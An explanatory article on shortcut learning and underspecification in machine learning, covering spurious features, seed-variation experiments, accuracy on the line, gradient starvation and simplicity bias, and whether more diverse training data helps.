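# Underspecification and Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning, and Whether Diverse Data Helps

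## What are shortcuts and underspecification?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. For example, a model might sort photographs of animals by the ground they stand on. Underspecification occurs when a training procedure could return many models that have equal test scores but behave differently elsewhere. The two problems overlap, and both tend to appear when a model is used outside the setting where it was developed, such as in a new hospital or with a new make of camera. The usual remedy is to collect training data from more places and more kinds of people.

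### Training and testing a model

In supervised learning, a computer program learns from examples that already carry the right answer, known as the label. The examples might be photographs marked "cow" or "camel". The developer chooses a class of possible models, often a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine how an image becomes an answer. A loss function puts a price on each wrong answer. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, then searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In the notation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, slightly expanded, that is

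$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where each $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters and $\ell$ the loss. The formula has no term for the reason an answer is right.

Before training, developers set aside a random part of the data, and afterwards they measure how well the model does on it. This is an in-distribution test, because the examples are new to the model but come from the same source as the training data. Developers also tune the model's design by trial and error against held-out data of this kind, so in-distribution performance guides their design choices too (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022, *Predicting is not Understanding*). A random split also puts any quirk in how the data was collected into both parts. For example, the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from different writers working under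 different conditions, and its curators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) observes that this shuffling discarded information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. It can be as small as a change in camera location. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures taken on other days at the same ten locations, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new locations with the same species in the same region.

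### What the scores measure

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%.

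Medical models usually give a probability, so evaluating them requires other measures, such as AUROC and calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. The model's AUROC was 0.91. This means that, given one random woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model assigns the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 women with an estimated risk of 20% have cancer. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would ruin its calibration but would not change its AUROC.

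Neither measure shows why a model is right. For example, two hospitals might each have 100 patients, of whom 5 have the disease at the first hospital and 40 at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital, and predicts a 5% or 40% risk accordingly, is perfectly calibrated on the pooled patients and has an AUROC of about 0.75, but its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5.

### Features and rules

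The standard example of a shortcut is an image classifier that uses the background to recognize cows. Beery and colleagues showed that a commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but tagged a picture of cows on a beach with "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no cow. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this observation into a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

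In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature, which bears on the label for the intended reason. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, which goes with the label in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. The rule "green means cow" is the shortcut. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that much of the literature uses "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, but distinguishing the feature from the rule is useful because a model doesn't always use a spurious feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes this distinction formal. An attribute $a$ correlates with a label $y$ when $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. This correlation is a property of the data, and a trained model may rely on only some of the spuriously correlated attributes.

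The core feature depends on the task, so no formula can identify it. Teney and colleagues give the example of traffic signs, where it would be sensible to put colour ahead of shape.

### Fifty cows and fifty camels

A developer with 50 photographs of cows and 50 of camels could try two rules for telling them apart. The animal rule uses the animal's shape. The background rule labels a photograph "cow" if it shows grass and "camel" if it shows sand.

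| The photographs | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All cows on grass, all camels on sand | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Five cows on sand, five camels on grass | 100% | 90% |
| 3. The same ten exceptions, animals hard to see | 85% | 90% |

When every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, the data doesn't favour either rule. Both rules again score 100% on an in-distribution test, and they would also score 100% on a million more photographs of the same kind. This is called underspecification, and it means that something other than the data has to determine which rule the model learns, such as the design of the network or how training searches for parameters. The outcome isn't necessarily random. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this in one case for a small network. When the core feature takes a more complicated function to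 read than the spurious feature, and the spurious feature's link to the label is as strong as possible, the spurious feature ends up dominating.

With ten exceptions, the background rule is 90% accurate, and its worst-group accuracy is zero because it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The animal rule now has the lower error, but standard training often fails to find it, even though such training is meant to minimize error. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) divided images of handwritten digits into two classes and added a two-valued feature to each image to stand in for the background. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes. Even so, the stronger the link between the added feature and the label in training, the worse a simple linear classifier did when they reversed that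 link. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that networks can rely more on a less predictive feature if it is easier to extract.

The photographs with hard-to-see animals pose a different problem. If the animal is clearly visible in 70 photographs and lost in fog in the other 30, the animal rule has to guess on those 30. It gets 70 right plus 15 by luck, or 85%. A combined rule could use the animal where it is visible and the ground in the fog. If the exceptions are spread evenly, it gets 70 plus 27 right, or 97%. The best-scoring model on these data therefore has to use the ground. The test score conflicts with the intended behaviour, and searching more carefully for the lowest error would only make a model more certain to use the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression models, in which relying on a spurious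 feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

Some definitions in the literature cover only this last situation. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but carries none when the model is in use. In the first two rows of the table, the animal's shape completely determines the label, so the ground adds no information and would not count as spurious under this definition, although a model may well use it.

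### The formal definition

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with the expected risk of a model $f$, which is its average loss over everything the training distribution $P$ could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

From the class $\mathcal{F}$ of available models they single out those whose risk is near the minimum. With an explicit tolerance $\epsilon$, the set is

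$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon \}$$

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many members of this set. This is a problem when those members behave differently on data from other distributions, because a procedure that selects only by risk on $P$ cannot distinguish between them.

The tolerance comes from related research on "Rashomon sets", named after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% loss in accuracy as a typical tolerance. If the tolerance is 3%, the loss is the error rate, and the photographs are representative of their source, then both rules belong to $\mathcal{F}^*$ when the link between animal and ground is perfect. With ten exceptions and clearly visible animals, the background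 rule falls outside $\mathcal{F}^*$ because it is ten points less accurate than the best rule. In the fog, the animal rule falls outside because it is twelve points less accurate than the combined rule, so the behaviour the developer wanted is no longer among the near-best options.

The number of models in the set is a poor guide to how much they differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than varying the order of the training examples, but those networks disagreed more. Two networks could also give the same answer by relying on different features. These results concern only data from the training source. Teney and colleagues also consider data from elsewhere, and define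 the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class taken up by models that fit the training and validation data well but disagree on that outside data.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a practical way to tell underspecification from structural conflict. If the conflict lies in the data, as when doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reveal the diagnosis, two identically trained models should show the same defect in use. If the problem is underspecification, they can behave very differently, as models did in the researchers' experiments, where often only the random seed differed.

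### Shortcuts as rules that pass the usual test

Some decision rules fit the training data, and some of those also pass an in-distribution test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as the rules that pass this test but fail on systematically different data, where the intended solution still works. In one example, a simple network was trained to classify small images of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same positions but was reduced to guessing when the positions varied, so it had learned to classify by location.

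At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test in that experiment: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. If a harder test randomized the sizes, the pixel-counting rule would fail but the location rule would still pass. A stress test detects a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the shortcut's feature and the label. The training data allowed the location rule, but according to the paper, a convolutional network could not have used it, because such networks are designed to respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears.

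The rules that pass the ordinary test correspond roughly to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Underspecification describes a training procedure together with its data, whereas a shortcut is a single rule. Underspecification explains how a shortcut can pass testing unnoticed, but it does not mean that a shortcut will emerge. Near-best models may also differ in ways that involve no shortcut, such as their sensitivity to blur. The scheme of Geirhos and colleagues assumes that the intended solution is among the rules that pass. In the fog example it is not, so structural conflict needs separate treatment.

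### Which kind of variety?

"Data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently", Geirhos and colleagues write, and shortcut opportunities do not vanish when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Size is different from variety, however, and "diversity" has been used to mean many things. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse. Only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data, and some curators treated scale itself as diversity. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, list five meanings from that review: the content of the data, the place of collection, the domain, the demographics of the people in the data and the background of the annotators.

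For shortcuts, the kinds of variety in data that matter most to distinguish are content, source and population. In photographs of cows, variety of content means cows lying down, at dusk or seen from behind. Variety of source means photographs from another country or camera. Variety of population means more breeds or, in medicine, patients of different ages, sexes and ancestries. A dataset can have any of these without the others. For example, a single hospital may scan a very mixed population with one scanner, and five hospitals may serve similar populations.

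Data from more sources doesn't necessarily include cows on sand. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures have a green background and one where 90% do. The difference suggests that the link between cows and green backgrounds is unstable, but training on the pooled pictures doesn't make use of it. With equal numbers from each country, 85% of the cows still have a green background. A new source can also introduce a new shortcut. If the second country's pictures are mostly of camels, and its camera gives them a bluish cast, then the cast predicts "camel". Sourget and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays, where adding images from a second scanner led to shortcut learning.

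In the cow and camel example, variety rules out the background rule only through photographs on which it disagrees with the animal rule. If half of each animal were photographed on each kind of ground, the background rule would be right only 50% of the time, and the animal rule would be more accurate even in fog. But that developer knew to break the link between animal and background. A hospital consortium that pools its scans usually doesn't know which link to break, so it has to hope that the variety it can get includes enough of the right exceptions for training to use.

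## How do we know that good test scores leave a model's behaviour undetermined?

A developer usually trains a model once and never sees the other models that would have scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues looked for those models by retraining with changes only to details that should not matter. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknown numbers and no neural network.

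### Forecasting an epidemic

The forecast divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered. The transmission rate $\beta$ describes how fast infected people pass the disease on, and $D$ is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. The number of infected people then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

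At the start, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly $(\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and we can estimate only this difference from early case counts.

Suppose that infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, which means they double about every three and a half days. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fits, because $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. A disease with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ fits equally well, because $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. What happens later depends on the product $R = \beta D$, the number of people whom a single case infects at the outset. The share of the population infected at the peak is

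$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

For the ten-day disease, $R$ is 3 and 30% of the population is infected at the peak. For the two-day disease, $R$ is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and used a computer to search for the values of $\beta$ and $D$ that best fitted the early cases. The result depended on the starting value of $D$. Two fits matched the observed cases equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Because the same equations had generated the cases, the disagreement came entirely from the limits of the early data. More precise early counts would barely help. Epidemiologists instead use other kinds of evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, which help estimate $D$, and surveys of how often people meet, which help estimate $\beta$.

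### Swapping genetic markers

A similar problem arises with real data in genetics. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated with each other that researchers cannot easily tell which one affects the trait. They therefore group correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. Which variant they keep hardly affects accuracy in the population that supplied the data, but a variant that is correlated with the causal one there may not be in another population.

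D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 genetic scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye, each time choosing different representatives from groups of correlated genetic variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants held back from training, but their errors varied far more from score to score on participants the researchers classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the scores ranked in the same order in both groups and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. One score, which followed the selection rule of the popular genetics program PLINK, did slightly better than the others on British participants but no better on non-British participants.

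### Retraining the same network

Nobody can list all the near-best versions of a neural network with millions of parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same network several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's starting parameters. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal in-distribution scores, then compared them on stress tests.

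A defect that the models share could come from the data, so the researchers looked for disagreement between the models. They checked whether the disagreement was large compared with the spread in ordinary test scores, whether those scores predicted it, and whether it was too systematic to be sampling noise.

They used three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test divides the ordinary test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately.
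- A shifted test uses new data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs or images from another camera.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of a single example, such as "man" to "woman" in a sentence, and checks whether the model's output changes when it should not.

A model's average score on a shifted test set can hide what the model is responding to. A contrastive test, which changes one detail of the input, can isolate this if someone has thought of the right detail to change.

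The researchers also proved that random choices in training can matter in this way. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, any two random draws of the first set produce networks with indistinguishable in-distribution error. Yet a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple one network's error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Because the researchers tailored this shift to the network it harmed, the proof does not show how often a natural shift would expose the weakness.

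### Photographs, eyes and skin

The largest of the image experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, with different seeds. They also took BiT, a much larger network already trained on a huge image collection, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and digitally corrupted copies of the ImageNet test pictures. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

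| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. On pictures with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, it varied by only a fraction of a percentage point, which would matter little in most applications. But copies with similar accuracy can still disagree on many individual pictures. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

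The medical experiments were smaller. One used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more on this camera than on the standard test set. Small samples produce more scatter, and the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that accounted for sample size still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions were also calibrated similarly on all four familiar cameras but markedly differently on the new one. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed predicted risk could therefore refer quite different numbers of people depending on which version it used.

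The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. To see whether chance could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they examined. For the other, type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, the p-value was 0.03. If the four tests were independent, at least one result that low would occur by chance about one time in nine. The researchers called the finding exploratory.

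### Stereotypes and hospital routines

The language experiments involved more models and produced clearer differences. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on a particular task. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, giving 100 models for each task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The models did almost equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For the contrastive test, the researchers measured how much closer a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

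On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, every model was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different types of model. More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender (rank correlation 0.08), so the task did not require the stereotype. Models that shared a pretraining run also tended to resemble each other, so a developer who fine-tunes one pretrained model with many seeds would see only part of the possible variation.

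A hospital model had the same problem with a different kind of spurious feature. It used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict, every six hours, whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Most patients have a routine blood test in the morning, and patients whom doctors are worried about have extra tests at other times. The timing and choice of tests therefore help predict risk, but they depend on the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition, and routines differ between hospitals.

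D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that did not bear directly on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. The changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model that never received the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. That points to underspecification, because removing the feature would have lowered the test score if there were a structural conflict.

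Varying only the seed probably understates the problem, since developers also make arbitrary choices about step sizes, data formats and much else. A stress-test result for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about its architecture or training method, so a fair comparison needs several seeds.

### Forcing models to differ

Retraining finds only the models that ordinary training happens to reach. Teney and colleagues searched more deliberately, by training several models together and penalising any two that responded to the same features. For an image $x$, the gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ records how the output of model $f$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. The penalty for models $f_1$ and $f_2$ is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

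$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

The penalty is 1 when the models are sensitive to exactly the same pattern of changes and 0 when their sensitivities are unrelated. With this penalty alone, the models could differ only in their response to meaningless combinations of pixels that no real photograph contains. To prevent this, a second penalty keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. The number of accurate models that can satisfy both conditions indicates how underspecified the task is.

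Teney and colleagues applied the method to a system that answers questions about pictures. They obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the images. This shows that such models exist, while the seed experiments show that ordinary training produces models that differ. Teney and colleagues concluded that in-distribution scores cannot identify the model that will do best on data from other distributions unless the developer makes further assumptions.

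### Accuracy on the line

That conclusion seems to conflict with a well-known pattern. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy under distribution shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe this pattern as holding across many models, datasets and training settings. It is called "accuracy on the line" because the two accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted on a suitably stretched scale. If the pattern held everywhere, a developer could simply aim for the highest in-distribution accuracy.

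The ImageNet results show how both findings can be true. BiT was 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet and 36 points more accurate on pixelated pictures. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy on the other tests varied. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good guide for choosing between networks, but it gives almost no help in choosing among copies of the same network.

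Scaling up does not necessarily reduce the scatter, either. On images with altered contrast, the scatter was wider for BiT than for ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues suggested that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining possible improvement as models grow. The line also describes only accuracy, so two models at the same point on it can still differ in calibration or in their use of stereotypes.

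Sanyal and colleagues found that the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift can be negative. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a spurious feature, and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. The correlation was negative among networks that had completely memorised the corrupted labels. It was weakly positive when the networks did not fully memorise them, and positive with clean labels. That much corruption is extreme, so the experiment shows only that a negative correlation is possible. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, so a larger dataset does not reliably improve accuracy under shift.

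### What an average over new data can hide

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of the popular datasets behind the line cannot be used to tell whether a model relies on spurious features, because those features are still linked to the label in the new data. They derived the conditions under which a shift does expose this reliance, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line.

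*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports the researchers' advice to favour datasets without the line and to avoid averaging results across datasets. Their argument undermines the line as evidence that shortcuts are harmless, but it doesn't establish how often the harmful kind of shift will occur when a model is in use. Someone could reasonably reply that a correlation that still holds in new hospitals or countries isn't spurious in any sense that matters.

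Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, answer that reply with chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 varied models on four X-ray collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the new collection for images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse on these images. Those models must have done well enough on the remaining 16,433 images to make the overall correlation positive.

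An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the two sets contained different families of network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often misclassified showed almost no correlation, so the selected X-rays were not simply the hard ones. The selection also did not just favour healthy or sick patients, since 39% of the chosen images showed no abnormality, compared with 38% of the whole collection.

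These checks make the pattern credible for models of this kind, but they do not identify the feature responsible. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, were more common in the subset, so radiologists could check whether the feature is related to those conditions. Such subsets were much smaller in some other datasets. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly negative subset had 250 of 3,929 images.

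The reversal did not appear when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without further training. The models' accuracy on the familiar X-rays correlated with their accuracy on the selected ones at 0.94. The researchers warned against reading this as robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on any of the five collections, so both sets of X-rays may have been equally new to them or, since many such datasets are public, equally familiar.

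## Why does training favour a shortcut over the intended feature?

When several rules fit the data equally well, training favours some over others. Researchers have two main explanations for why it so often settles on a shortcut. One is that models learn some features sooner than others, and those learned first can hinder learning of the rest. This can happen even when the core feature would be enough on its own. The other applies when the core feature is not enough. Using the spurious feature can then improve the model's predictions, for example when a disease is more common among patients who have that feature.

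### The first step of training

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The loss on one example is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,(w\cdot x)}\right)$$

where $x$ holds the features and $w$ their weights. Gradient descent reduces the average loss in small steps. At each step, it changes the weight $w_j$ in proportion to the average over all examples of

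$$(1-p)\; y\, x_j$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the right answer. If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every example, so the first change is half the average product of feature and label.

Suppose the core feature has size 1 and always matches the label. Its average product with the label is 1, so its weight grows at a rate of 0.5. The spurious feature has size 3, perhaps because grass fills more of the picture than the cow does, and it matches the label 95% of the time. Its average product with the label is 3 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 2.7, so its weight grows at a rate of 1.35. The less reliable feature therefore gains weight 2.7 times as fast.

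*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the general condition for linear models of this kind. The spurious feature dominates early learning when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the sizes of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. In simulations, the model's behaviour changed where the formula predicted. In the example above, exceptions would have to rise from 5% of the data to a third before the two features started level.

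### Examples that stop contributing

With a step size of 1, the weights after the first step are 0.5 for the core feature and 1.35 for the spurious one. The model now classifies 95% of the examples correctly with high confidence, so the factor $1-p$ is close to zero for those examples.

| | Examples that fit the shortcut | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 95% | 5% |
| Probability of the right answer at the start | 50% | 50% |
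| Probability of the right answer after one step | 99% | 3% |
| Share of the next change in the core weight | 17% | 83% |

The core feature is present in every example, but most examples now add little to its weight. The next change in that weight is only about 0.06, down from 0.5.

This small model recovers because the exceptions push the core weight up and the spurious weight down. It classifies the exceptions correctly after a little over 20 steps. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that in a setting like this, the classifier with the widest margin between the classes does not use the spurious feature, but gradient descent approaches that classifier extremely slowly. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions one by one and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

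*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

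It has been proved that, in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength, strengthening one feature makes the network less responsive to the other.

In a task with two features, they also found that slightly shifting the training points was enough to make a network with 500 hidden units use only one feature. After the shift, a straight line could just separate the classes. Neither longer training nor the usual forms of regularisation made the network use the other feature.

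Their experiment on photographs of celebrities suggests that the information a network fails to learn is often in the data. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of about 162,000 training images. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 40.4% on blond men. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident on examples it already fits that they stop affecting training. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, and the average fell to 91.6%. They had tuned the penalty separately for each class, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

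### Digits above vehicles

In both examples so far, the spurious feature was stronger or more common. Training can also favour a feature because a simpler function can detect it, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs.

Researchers built images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half gave the answer. They trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled one half at a time between test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect on their outputs. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy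 when trained on them alone.

In another experiment, a straight line could separate the two classes using the simple feature, but with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other features allowed 100% accuracy but was more complex, with the classes alternating across seven bands. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95% and made no use of the complex ones. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The result held across many combinations of training settings, but the data were artificial, and the researchers only conjectured that real datasets behave the same way.

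Real networks tend to learn simple patterns first. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models develop a component that predicts the next word from the current one alone. But the paper notes that training might favour these simple patterns because they are frequent rather than because they are simple.

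A preference for simple rules can also help a model cope with new data. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs whose top-left pixel is always red. A rule that swaps the two answers when that pixel is yellow would fit the training data, but a preference for rules that use few features can exclude it. They prove that a rule chosen this way will work on new data if the features that it and the true rule use are distributed as they were in training. A rule based on the background also uses few features, but the guarantee no longer applies when the backgrounds change.

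### Larger steps

The outcome depends partly on training settings. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed this for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Large steps make a network's weights grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on examples where the shortcut fails. The loss on a wrong answer keeps rising with confidence, while the loss on a right answer shrinks towards zero, so these examples come to dominate training and push the network away from the shortcut. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can memorise the examples instead.

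In one test, each image contained a dim digit that set the label and a brighter digit that matched it in 97.5% of training images. When the two digits were unrelated in the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% depending on the learning rate used in training, and larger rates generally did better. The learning rate had a much smaller effect in other tests. Accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1% for a simple network on coloured digits, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% for a larger pretrained network on the celebrity photographs.

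The mechanism needs exceptions to the shortcut, and Shah and colleagues' images of digits and vehicles had none. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which training favours shortcuts when each step is computed from the whole dataset, and core features when each step is computed from a small random batch. This result may also depend on exceptions, because Shah and colleagues' networks learned from random batches and still used only the digits.

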